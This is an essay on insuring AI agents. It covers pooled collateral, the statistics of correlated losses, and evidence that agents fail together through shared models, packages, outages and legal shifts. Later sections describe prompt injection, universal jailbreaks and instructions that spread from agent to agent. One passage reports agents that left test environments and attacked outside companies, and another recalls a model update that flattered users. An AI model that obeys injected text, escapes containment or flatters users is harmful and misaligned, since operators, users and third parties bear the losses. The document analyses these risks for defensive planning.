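# Correlated failures among AI agents and the limits of pooled collateral

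## Why pooling works when losses are independent

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, defines an agent roughly as a program that takes instructions in ordinary language, makes a plan and acts on it with little or no human oversight. An agent combines a reasoning engine, usually a large language model, with a harness, the software that connects the model to the user and to outside tools. Through those tools an agent can edit a database, send an email or make a payment. Paying became easier in May 2025 with the launch of x402, a protocol that lets programs buy data, computing time and other services over the web. One way to make sure there is money to cover the losses an agent causes is to collect it in advance. Locking up enough for every agent separately is very expensive, but a shared fund costs far less if the agents'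 losses are mostly unrelated.

### Bonds, pools and mutuals

Users currently have little protection against losses caused by AI agents. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) describes how a Replit coding agent deleted a production database. Replit's chief executive promised the user a refund, but only as a goodwill gesture. The business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in mid-2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions, and a deleted database can easily cost more than that.

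The size of the gap depends on the job. If an agent makes a slide deck, the user can put the fee in escrow, where a third party holds it until the work arrives. But a trading agent needs the user's capital before anyone can check the result, so holding back the fee protects very little. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying Trust* that jobs like this need the safeguards used in older trades, such as a building contractor's performance bond or a trader's margin deposit. Both are forms of collateral, also called a stake or bond, which is money that a party locks up in advance and loses if a covered failure occurs. Reputation can also discourage cheating, but it is a weak restraint on an agent that can drop its identity and return under a new one. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) therefore adds a stake to its model of such markets, which raises what the agent loses by cheating once.

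The simplest arrangement is a single bond. In the design by Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, the company behind an email assistant might promise that the assistant will write only to people on a fixed list, and back that promise with a deposit of 1 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), from which 0.1 ether is paid for each proven breach. A user who suspects a breach files a claim and also posts a small bond, which discourages frivolous claims. An independent verifier checks the log of the agent's actions, and if the verifier confirms the breach, a program on the blockchain pays the user from the deposit. Confiscating a stake under a fixed rule like this is called slashing. Ten proven claims would empty the deposit, and an eleventh would not be paid until the company refilled it.

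A pool replaces many separate deposits with one fund that pays for any member's losses. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes a system of rules for economies of agents. Under these rules, agents contribute to a stake pool to share the risk of slashing, and a fraction of each task's budget goes into an insurance reserve. A claimant can draw on far more money from a pool than from one agent's bond, but no more than the fund holds.

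In a mutual, the members own the pool and may have to pay in again if it runs short. The idea is very old. Berliner (1984), in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability*, cites a passage in the Talmud about donkey drivers in a caravan who insured one another. The nineteenth-century mathematician Cournot, in *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (English translation 2019), thought that mutual insurance showed its advantages when losses arrive together. He pointed out that a fire which destroys a whole town upsets every calculation based on independent events, and that an insurer charging fixed premiums is then close to being a gambler. However, the right to charge members again is worth only what they can still pay, which may be little if the same event has hit most of them.

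### What independence does to the average

Two agents' losses are independent if knowing that one has failed doesn't help you predict whether the other will. Take 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a single $100,000 loss. If they are independent, the chance that any two given agents both fail in the same year is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000.

Write L₁, L₂ and so on for the members' losses in a year, N for the number of members, and A for the average loss:

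A = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N) / N

Under the plainest sharing rule, which the actuarial course notes *Pooling and Insurance* set out, every member pays A at the end of the year, whether or not it caused a loss itself. This does nothing to the total. What changes is how predictable each member's bill is. Call the variance of one agent's loss σ². The variances of independent losses add up, so the variance of the sum is Nσ², and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N²:

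Var(A) = σ² / N

As N grows, the variance of the average loss goes to zero and the average approaches the expected loss. This is the form of the law of large numbers that insurers use. In the example, the expected loss is 1% of $100,000, or $1,000 per agent. The variance of one agent's loss is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100,000², so the standard deviation (σ) is about $9,950. For the average over 1,000 agents, the standard deviation is about $315.

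*Portfolio-aware scenario transfer of reserve movements* (2026), a study of syndicates in the Lloyd's insurance market, uses the square-root rule as one of two benchmarks. The standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of size when blocks of business are independent, and in proportion to size when they are fully dependent, in which case a bigger book is no steadier relative to its size than a small one. Both benchmarks assume finite variance, so sufficiently heavy-tailed losses can break them. Here every loss is capped at $100,000, so the variance is finite. A pool that promised to pay any loss in full could not assume this.

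### The worst 1% of years

The standard deviation describes how much the bill moves about in general, but a pool fails in its bad years. Expected shortfall measures those directly: it is the average loss in the worst given share of outcomes, for example the worst 1%. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, gave a definition that also works for losses that come in whole steps, as counts of failures do. With the signs turned so that losses are positive, it reads:

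ES_α(L) = (1/α) × { E[L; L > q] + q × (α − P(L > q)) }

Here α is the share of worst outcomes, and q is the smallest loss that L exceeds with probability α or less. E[L; L > q] is the expected loss when losses of q or below count as zero. If losses above q have a total probability of less than 1%, the last term adds enough of the outcomes at exactly q to reach 1%.

In the example, the number of failures in a year follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10. The worst 1% of years includes all years with 19 or more failures, which have a probability of 0.69%, and enough years with exactly 18 to make up the other 0.31%. These years average 19.3 failures, which cost the pool $1.93 million, or about $1,900 per agent.

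A single agent fails in 1% of years, so it owes $100,000 in every one of its worst 1% of years. If a thousand agents each posted a bond to that standard, they would lock up $100 million in total. The pool meets the same standard with about one fiftieth of that amount.

| Independent agents in the pool | Expected loss per agent | Standard deviation of the average | Expected shortfall per agent, worst 1% |
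|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $9,950 | $100,000 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $995 | $4,405 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $315 | $1,928 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $99 | $1,275 |

With 10,000 agents, the worst 1% of years averages about 127.5 failures, or roughly $1,300 per agent. The part above the expected loss has fallen from $928 to $275, a slightly larger drop than the square-root rule alone would give. Insurance prices fall in a similar way. *The impact of systemic risk on the diversification benefits* (2013) works through a pool in which the loading (the extra charge per policy for bearing risk) falls with the square root of the number of policies.

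Even with a fund equal to the expected shortfall, the pool of 1,000 would run short in any year with 20 or more failures, which happens about once in 300 years. It would seldom run short by much, because 30 or more failures would occur only about once in five million years. Independence makes large losses this rare, which keeps the pool cheap.

Whether pooling appears to reduce risk depends on the measure used. A common alternative to expected shortfall, value at risk, reports the loss at the edge of the worst 1% of years and ignores the size of any larger losses. For the pool, that is 18 failures, or $1,800 per agent, which is close to its expected shortfall. For a lone agent it is zero, because the agent gets through exactly 99% of years without a loss. By this measure, pooling a thousand agents raises their total risk from zero to $1.8 million. Acerbi and Tasche objected to value at risk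 on these grounds. Expected shortfall never rates a pool as riskier than the sum of its members, and *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (2002), their follow-up paper, proves that this also holds for stepped distributions.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove that for independent losses with finite variance, expected shortfall per agent converges to the expected loss as the fleet grows. In the example, the expected loss is $1,000, and the buffer above it shrinks toward zero. The theorem also covers agents that share a common shock, for which expected shortfall per agent stays above the expected loss however large the fleet becomes.

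### The term that does not shrink

The variance formula shows where such a gap comes from. Suppose that every pair of agents has the same correlation, ρ, between their losses. The variance of the sum now contains N variances of σ² and also N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by N² gives:

Var(A) = σ²/N + (1 − 1/N) × ρσ²

The first term is the same as in the independent case, and it still shrinks as the pool grows. The second term rises slightly as members join and levels off at ρσ². The size law in the Lloyd's study has the same general form, with one part that falls as the book grows and another that stays constant.

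Even a very small correlation can make the second term dominate. If ρ is 0.01, the chance that a given pair of agents both fail in one year rises from one in 10,000 to about two in 10,000, a change too small to notice by watching two agents. But the standard deviation of the average loss over 1,000 agents rises from $315 to $1,043. With 10,000 agents it is still $1,000, and adding more members can never bring it below $995, which is the standard deviation for a pool of only 100 independent agents.

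Whether pooling works depends on the average covariance over all pairs. Cummins and Hall (1974), in *Curricular Concepts in Risk and Insurance*, state the condition for insurance as the requirement that this average should be zero. A few closely linked agents are therefore tolerable in a very large pool, but a weak link between every pair is not. The formula gives the spread of the average loss but not the losses in the worst 1% of years, since two pools with the same ρ can have quite different tails.

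### Independence as a criterion of insurability

Insurance theory has long had a place for this condition. In 1982 Baruch Berliner of the Swiss Reinsurance Company published a set of criteria for telling insurable risks from uninsurable ones, and later writers have applied it to one new risk after another. Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, list nine criteria in three groups:

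- **Actuarial:** losses occur at random, the maximum possible loss is manageable, the average loss per event is moderate, loss events are frequent enough, and neither hidden information nor careless behaviour by the insured is excessive.
- **Market:** the premium covers the insurer's costs and buyers can afford it, and the limits on cover are acceptable to them.
- **Societal:** the cover fits public policy, and the law allows it.

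The first of the nine criteria, randomness of loss occurrence, includes both independence and the requirement that losses be predictable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the list to six for AI and lists loss independence separately, as the third, "so the law of large numbers operates". Listing it separately seems better for agents, because an agent's failures can be random individually and still coincide with other agents' failures.

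Independence is a matter of degree. Biener and colleagues found that 16.8% of 994 cyber losses were related to a loss at another firm. Most were therefore isolated, yet they still counted highly interrelated losses among the main obstacles to a cyber insurance market. In the 1984 paper, Berliner used independence to derive the law of large numbers but did not require it of every new risk. An insurer gains from adding any risk that lowers its standard deviation relative to its premium income, and a correlated risk can do that. The formula above likewise implies that moderately correlated agents are still worth pooling, up to the point where the second term dominates.

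Without independence, the second criterion, the maximum possible loss, is also harder to meet. For the pool of 1,000 agents, the maximum is $100 million, which would require every agent to fail in the same year. This is so unlikely when the agents are independent that it can be ignored. But if many of them run on the same foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model on which developers build many different agents), one defect could make a loss near that maximum much more likely. The figure of $1,900 per agent also assumes independence, so it may no longer hold if agents can fail together, even if each agent still has a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss.

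## How AI agents come to fail together

Agents with different owners may still depend on the same few suppliers. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the foundation models for more than 80% of deployments. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud provide roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents use. If the example pool of 1,000 agents matched the market, the largest of the three model providers would serve at least 267 members. If one defect made a tenth of those members fail in the same year, the pool would face about 27 claims, or $2.7 million, on top of its ordinary losses. The pool's expected shortfall was $1.93 million when failures were assumed to be independent.

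When several agents fail from one shared cause, engineers call it a common-mode failure. Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the chance that one event leads to many claims, and they usually control it by spreading policies across regions and industries. *AI-related systemic risks a challenge for insurance industry* (Si, 2026) reports that the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurer Armilla think spreading policies helps little when policyholders everywhere run nearly identical systems. For example, an AI agent that books dental appointments in Ohio and one that handles shipping in Oslo can receive the same faulty update within the same minute.

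Trout and colleagues distinguish three ways AI agents can fail together. A single point of failure is one component that many agents depend on, such as a model or a cloud region. Correlation, in the narrower sense they give the word, means that one outside trigger, such as a court ruling, raises losses at otherwise unrelated deployments. A systemic effect arises from interactions between agents. A pool can find most single points of failure by asking members for their suppliers, but it can learn little from a supplier list about legal exposure or which agents interact.

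### A faulty update or a withdrawn model

The CrowdStrike outage, which involved ordinary security software, is the best measure of what one bad update can cost insurers. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its software. The computers crashed, and many had to be repaired by hand. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already disabled 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Parametrix, which monitors cloud outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, and expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of that. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion.

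Insurers paid only a fraction of the total losses, partly because many policies don't cover lost business until after a waiting period of several hours. A collateral pool that pays on the first proven breach would have no waiting period to limit its payouts.

A foundation model can pass the same fault to many agents. When the provider replaces the model behind a default name, every agent that calls that name starts to behave differently, although its operator has changed nothing. The operators tested the old version, so their results no longer apply. The first complaints look like isolated mistakes. By the time someone connects them, the same mistake may have produced claims against many members of the pool.

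In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, to make it more agreeable. Many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. OpenAI had made the change on purpose, so a check for technical faults would have found nothing wrong. The complaints were mostly about conversation rather than money, but an over-agreeable agent that can grant refunds could lose its operator money on every disputed order. Operators can avoid such surprises by using a fixed, dated version of a model, where the provider offers one.

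Providers eventually retire even fixed versions of a model, and all the operators using one must then move to another by the same date. Because operators tune an agent's instructions and safeguards to one model's behavior, errors that the old tuning had suppressed may appear across the whole group within a few weeks. The amount of notice matters a great deal. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, then restored it for paying subscribers within days. Developers who used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API kept their access, so agents built that way continued to work as before.

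Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, whose remarks Leung and colleagues cite, has argued that insurers may be able to absorb a very large AI loss at one client, but cannot readily price a provider's mistake that affects many clients at once.

### Shared software around the model

Agents also have much of their software in common. In 2025 the security firm Noma found a flaw in Agentforce, the platform on which Salesforce's customers build sales and service agents. The flaw could have let an outsider extract confidential customer records, and Trout and colleagues note that it affected all Agentforce agents. Salesforce fixed it that September, before any known theft.

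Compromised software packages have caused breaches. Developers build agents from free packages, and an installer automatically fetches each one along with any others it needs. If an intruder takes over a maintainer's account and publishes a malicious version, every system set to use the latest version installs it. The malicious code then copies passwords and access keys. Stolen keys work until someone replaces them, so the thief can spread the thefts over weeks, and the pool may receive claims that look unrelated.

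On 24 March 2026, intruders published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that lets software call models from many providers in one common format. According to TechInformed, LiteLLM's developers said the attack probably began with Trivy, a security scanner the project used when preparing releases. The malicious versions were available for 46 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in that time. Hnyk also found that 2,337 other packages depended on LiteLLM, and that 88% of them had no version limit that would have kept the malicious releases out.

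A download count overstates the number of victims, because one company's automated systems may install the same package many times. CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* reports that 2,500 companies were potentially compromised. At least one large customer, Mercor, has confirmed a breach. Mercor, a $10 billion startup that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

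Operators who had pinned LiteLLM (told the installer to accept only one known version) were not exposed. Some exposed systems had received LiteLLM indirectly, through an agent framework or another tool, according to the security firm SOCRadar, so their operators may never have heard of it.

A similar attack followed within seven months. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) describes a malicious release in October that intruders published through the accounts of three LiteLLM engineers. On 17 November someone uploaded two malicious versions of Microsoft's package for building agents, which has about 41,000 downloads a week. Both versions were gone within an hour, and Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, found that the thieves had captured at most 50 batches of data, though a single batch could contain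 working keys to a company's cloud account. A pool that treats such events as once-in-a-century shocks would be hard to justify after three in eight months.

### Outages

An outage causes claims when it stops an agent partway through a task that cannot wait. The agent may have bought only one half of a hedge, or it may miss a payment deadline. The pool pays only if its rules cover downtime, which its designer should settle early. In October 2025, a fault in an AWS region in Virginia disrupted thousands of online services for much of a day, and CyberCube estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million.

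On the morning of 3 September 2026, three AI providers had trouble. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that errors began at about 13:23 UTC at Anthropic and at 13:30 at Grok, SpaceXAI's model. A routing error began locking some users out of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex at 14:43, and OpenAI had a fix in place by 15:17. All three providers therefore had problems at once for about half an hour. US users filed more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT alone, according to *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026).

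Two of the three outages may have shared a cause. SpaceXAI confirmed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" (Xinhua, *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages*, 2026). Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in June that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for a whole data centre. Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" without naming a supplier, and nobody has publicly confirmed a link. OpenAI's routing error looks like a separate event.

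For a collateral pool, failures that coincide by chance matter less than AI companies leasing equipment from the same provider. An operator who buys from two competing AI companies would reasonably assume that they run on separate equipment, and neither company's product page is likely to mention a shared provider.

### Triggers that need no common supplier

Agents with no suppliers in common can still share a weakness. Language models cannot reliably tell the text they are meant to process from instructions hidden in it. Attacks that exploit this are known as prompt injection. Leung and colleagues point to a risky design called the lethal trifecta, in which an agent can access private data, read content from strangers and send messages out. Any agent built this way is exposed to prompt injection, whichever model it uses.

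If someone publishes an attack technique that works on most models, attackers can try it against thousands of agents before the providers respond, and each operator sees only its own breach. Trout and colleagues list other weaknesses of this kind: universal jailbreaks (inputs that get past the safeguards of many models), poisoned training data, and flaws in the Model Context Protocol, a standard that many developers use to connect agents to tools. So far researchers have only demonstrated such attacks, and none has caused a major loss.

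A court ruling can produce many claims at once without any technical failure or change in the agents' behavior. If an appeal court decides that operators must pay for a type of harm they were not previously liable for, everyone who has suffered that harm can claim. Some claims may concern earlier years, when the pool set its stakes based on the old understanding of the law. Trout and colleagues recall that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

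There has been no such ruling on agents yet, but a small case shows how a court might reason. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about refunds, and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. That decision does not bind other courts, but an appeal court that reasoned the same way would change the legal position of every operator in its jurisdiction on the same day. Operators would also struggle to pass the bill on to model developers, since liability limits like those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms are common, as Bolivar notes in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

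A new model can also raise everyone's exposure even if it has no defect. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser by itself. Once attackers have such a model, existing software becomes easier to break into, and the 1% failure chance in the example may rise for all 1,000 members at once. Trout and colleagues discuss Mythos under dependence on model providers, but it seems closer to an outside trigger, because it can put agents at risk even if they don't run on it.

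### Failures that spread from agent to agent

In the cases so far, the event reaches each agent separately, but agents that deal with one another can also pass a failure along. An attacker plants instructions in a message to one agent, which follows them and copies them into its own messages to customers and suppliers. The agents that read those messages do the same. If a pool's members trade mainly with each other, claims on the pool would grow as the instructions spread, and the first and last victims might have no supplier in common. Researchers have built such self-spreading instructions as proofs of concept.

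Agents can also fail together without an attacker. Trout and colleagues draw on a taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues, which divides multi-agent failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Hammond and colleagues also warn of feedback loops in which each agent's reaction provokes the next. Trading programs have caused sudden market crashes in this way. A milder loop occurred in early 2023, when users coaxed Microsoft's Bing Chat into playing an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, and the character became easier to bring out.

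Operators often use one agent to check another's work, which should stop some errors from spreading. The check is weaker than it looks if both agents run on the same or similar models, because the second tends to miss the same errors as the first. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that a shared error then looks like agreement to the operator.

There is very little experience with multi-agent failures. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than fifty people worldwide study them full-time. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their agents had left test environments and attacked outside companies. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) mentions no reported damage.

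### What has limited the losses so far

The events differ a good deal in how much they show about cost:

| Outcome | Events |
|---|---|
| Losses with a published estimate | CrowdStrike update (2024), AWS outage (2025) |
| Harm or disruption, but no published estimate of the total loss | GPT-4o update (2025), LiteLLM and Microsoft package compromises (2026), overlapping AI outages (2026) |
| No reported loss | Agentforce flaw (2025), agents that left test environments (2026), universal jailbreaks, self-spreading instructions |

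Both estimates in the first row come from general computing, so a pool designer has to rely on evidence from that field for the size of a severe event. The AI cases are better evidence of how often shared components fail and how far a failure reaches.

Trout and colleagues give several reasons why joint failures may stay smaller than the market shares suggest. One is that each provider maintains several model families, which tend to fail in different ways. A quirk in a small, fast model need not appear in a slower reasoning model from the same company. This variety gives some protection against bad behaviour but much less against a failure of the equipment the models run on. The Anthropic outage on 3 September affected seven models at once, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1, according to the company's status page as recorded in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026).

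Most developers also keep a backup with a second provider, ready to take over at once. During the September outages, switching from Claude to ChatGPT or Grok might not have helped, although Google confirmed no problem with Gemini that day. A more basic limit is that an agent switches when its main model stops answering, so wrong answers don't trigger the switch.

Providers patch flaws quickly, and developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, so a hidden weakness has less time to build up losses than asbestos did. Researchers have also found most of the documented vulnerabilities before criminals used them at scale. The speed of repair is probably the strongest mitigating fact, but fast updating also carries a risk. Operators who install every new release at once get repairs early, but they would also have been the first to install the malicious versions of LiteLLM. Pinning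 a version protected operators in March, but it can also leave an old flaw in place.

### An inventory for three agents

Trout and colleagues list figures that nobody tracks systematically, such as the share of agents that rely on the same cloud companies, tools or data sources. A pool can collect these from its own members. Take three invented agents whose operators believe that they have nothing in common:

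| Item | Invoice agent | Travel agent | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Pays suppliers' bills | Books business trips | Orders factory parts |
| Main model | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
| Backup model | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
| Cloud | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
| Agent software | Written in-house | Open-source framework | Bought from a vendor |
| Payment route | Bank transfer | Company card | x402 |
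| Model gateway | LiteLLM, installed directly | LiteLLM, installed by the framework | LiteLLM, installed by the vendor's testing tool |
| Gateway version | Pinned | Latest | Latest |
| Reinstalls software | At each release | Every hour | Once a day |

A questionnaire about models and clouds would show three well-separated members whose only overlap is that each agent's backup is another agent's main model. It would not reveal the shared gateway, LiteLLM, which is somewhere most operators would not think to check. The travel agent's operator chose a framework that came with LiteLLM to handle switching between GPT and Gemini. The purchasing agent's operator has never installed LiteLLM, but the vendor's testing tool uses it to compare models, and that tool can read the same access keys as the agent.

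Suppose that a malicious version of LiteLLM is available for 46 minutes, as in March 2026. The invoice agent is safe because its operator pinned an earlier version. The travel agent reinstalls its software every hour, so it has about a 77% chance of picking up the malicious version. The purchasing agent reinstalls once a day, so its chance is about 3%. If the thieves get both agents' keys, they may be able to spend the clients' money, and the pool would receive claims from two members that use different models, clouds and payment routes.

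To find such an item, the pool needs a machine-generated list of every package on each member's systems, including packages installed as dependencies, along with the version rule and the reinstallation schedule. It needs a new list after every release, because a framework can add or drop a gateway without the operator noticing.

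## Measuring how strongly agents' failures are correlated

An inventory shows which members of a pool share a model or a package, but not how often the shared part makes them fail together. Studies of AI models working on the same questions have found a large overlap in their failures. It is much harder to say what those results mean for agents that do different jobs for different clients.

### Four measures

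Suppose two agents answer the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and each agent gets 200 wrong. They are both wrong on 120 questions, and on 72 of those they pick the same wrong option. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 40 questions.

Failure correlation measures the excess of joint failures over what independence would produce. With p₁ and p₂ for the two failure rates, it is:

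r = (P(both fail) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here r is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.5. In the pool of 1,000 agents every loss is $100,000, so r is also ρ, the correlation between losses in the earlier variance formula.

Another measure is how often two agents give the same wrong answer when both err. In this case, they match 72 times out of 120, or 60%. Agents guessing at random among three wrong options would match 33% of the time, but that baseline is too low if one wrong option is especially tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates a separate baseline for each question from the wrong answers of other models.

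Agreement beyond chance is (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). If answers are scored only as right or wrong, the two agents agree on 84% of questions, while unrelated agents with the same accuracy would agree on 68%. The result is 0.5 again, because the two measures are equal when both agents fail equally often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a stricter version, which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. Counting different wrong answers as disagreements, without using the probabilities, lowers the result to 0.4.

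The effective number of agents translates r into a group size:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The average loss of N correlated agents has a variance of σ²/N_eff, where N_eff is the effective number of independent agents. As N grows, N_eff approaches but never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation between any two agents' losses. If r is 0.5, the average loss of 1,000 agents has about the same variance as that of two independent agents.

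| Measure | Calculation | Result | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure correlation | (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 72 / 120 | 60% | 33% |
| Agreement beyond chance, right or wrong | (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Agreement beyond chance, by answer | (0.792 − 0.653) / 0.347 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Effective number, two agents | 2 / 1.5 | 1.33 | 2 |

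The relevant measure for a pool is the correlation between failures, because the pool pays for two failures whether or not the agents made the same mistake. Matching wrong answers are more useful for diagnosis, since two agents that pay the same wrong account probably share a flaw.

### Models answering the same questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. It compares 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford University's HELM leaderboard, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on HELM, compared with 33% expected by chance, and 42% of the time on Hugging Face, compared with about 13% by chance.

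Models from the same company had more errors in common, but on HELM accuracy mattered more. In the HELM regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of their joint errors, and sharing a company adds only two points. Two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average fail less often, but they agree on about 74% of their joint errors, even when they come from different companies.

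In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 already settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. At that mean, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

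The method produces part of that correlation, because both errors in a pair are measured against the same outcome. If half of the questions resolved to yes, and two forecasters chose unrelated probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2 without reading the questions, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.86. The correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the three models reason alike.

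*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by recording only whether each agent was right or wrong. Ten agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, started with $100 each and traded on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets of 5 to 40 agents did no better than a single agent. The questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, which may have raised the correlation.

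Agents that run on the same model can still differ. Begin and colleagues reduced the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 by raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. They attribute most of the overlap to preference optimization, the training stage in which a model learns to produce the answers people prefer. In one model family, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

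Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tried a related kind of training on three small models and found a slight fall in correlation. Their training run was very short, so the cause remains open. They also used three more recent models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, as judges to choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. The errors of ten weaker judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of only 0.18 on the same pairs.

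*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found the same link with capability in trading decisions. The study gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to a mispriced asset. The remainder was more similar between more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of such models could not reduce the variance below about half that of a single model, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.48.

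Some results fall well outside this range. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), eight models had a mean correlation of 0.90 across 62 tasks, but the figure for Claude and Gemini was 0.12. A pool's correlation estimate could be off by a factor of seven if it came from one such study.

### Agents carrying out tasks

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, examined 19 coding agents that each tried to fix the same 500 bugs in open-source software. Two agents that ran Claude Opus 4.5 in different frameworks had the same outcome on 93% of the bugs. They failed on 20.8% and 21.7%, so the formula gives a failure correlation of about 0.8. Two agents that ran the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on 71%, and the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.5. Agents with the same framework but different models agreed on 47% to 88%. The model therefore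 seems to matter more than the framework, at least for ordinary mistakes.

All 19 agents failed on 55 of the bugs. If their failures had been independent, there would almost certainly have been no such bug. Twelve of the 55 needed only a small change to one file, and human reviewers had rated them as quick to fix. In most of these twelve, the best agents found the right file but fixed the symptom instead of the cause. In *DeployBench* (2026), where agents install and run software from research projects, all five models failed on 19 tasks. Those tasks account for 95 of the 181 failed runs.

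Agents that fail together may do so for different reasons. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) grouped the failures of 22 combinations of model and harness by the mistake behind them, such as planning a step without taking it. Four of nine closely related pairs shared a type of mistake, compared with 26 of 181 other pairs. Nine pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the higher rate among related pairs is consistent with the coding results.

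Insecure code is closer to something a pool would pay for. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), three models wrote email, file-monitoring and web-scraping programs from identical prompts, and only three vulnerabilities were unique to one model. An attacker who learned to exploit one of the shared flaws could look for it in code written by any of the three.

### Why these are not loss correlations

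If two agents have the same failure rate p and their failures have correlation r, the chance that one fails given that the other has failed is p + r(1 − p). With p at 1% and r at Spiro's 0.77, that chance is about 77%. A single claim on the example pool would imply roughly 770 more in the same year. By comparison, the CrowdStrike update disabled less than 1% of Windows computers.

The main reason for the gap is that every model in these experiments works on the same question. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) isolates this effect using small models that estimated unfamiliar quantities. Repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.91. Subtracting the average error for each question and run reduced the correlation to at most 0.03. Subtracting only the average error for each question left a correlation of up to 0.65 for one model, because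 some runs had used different versions of the prompt. So copies of a model err together mainly when they have the same question or the same instructions.

Members of a pool rarely have exactly the same task. Suppose two agents face the same case a fraction s of the time and unrelated cases otherwise. If r is the correlation between their failures on the same case, their overall failure correlation is s × r. For example, when r is 0.7 and s is 1%, it is 0.007. Nobody has published a value of s for working agents. A popular prompt injection could suddenly raise s by exposing thousands of agents to the same malicious text.

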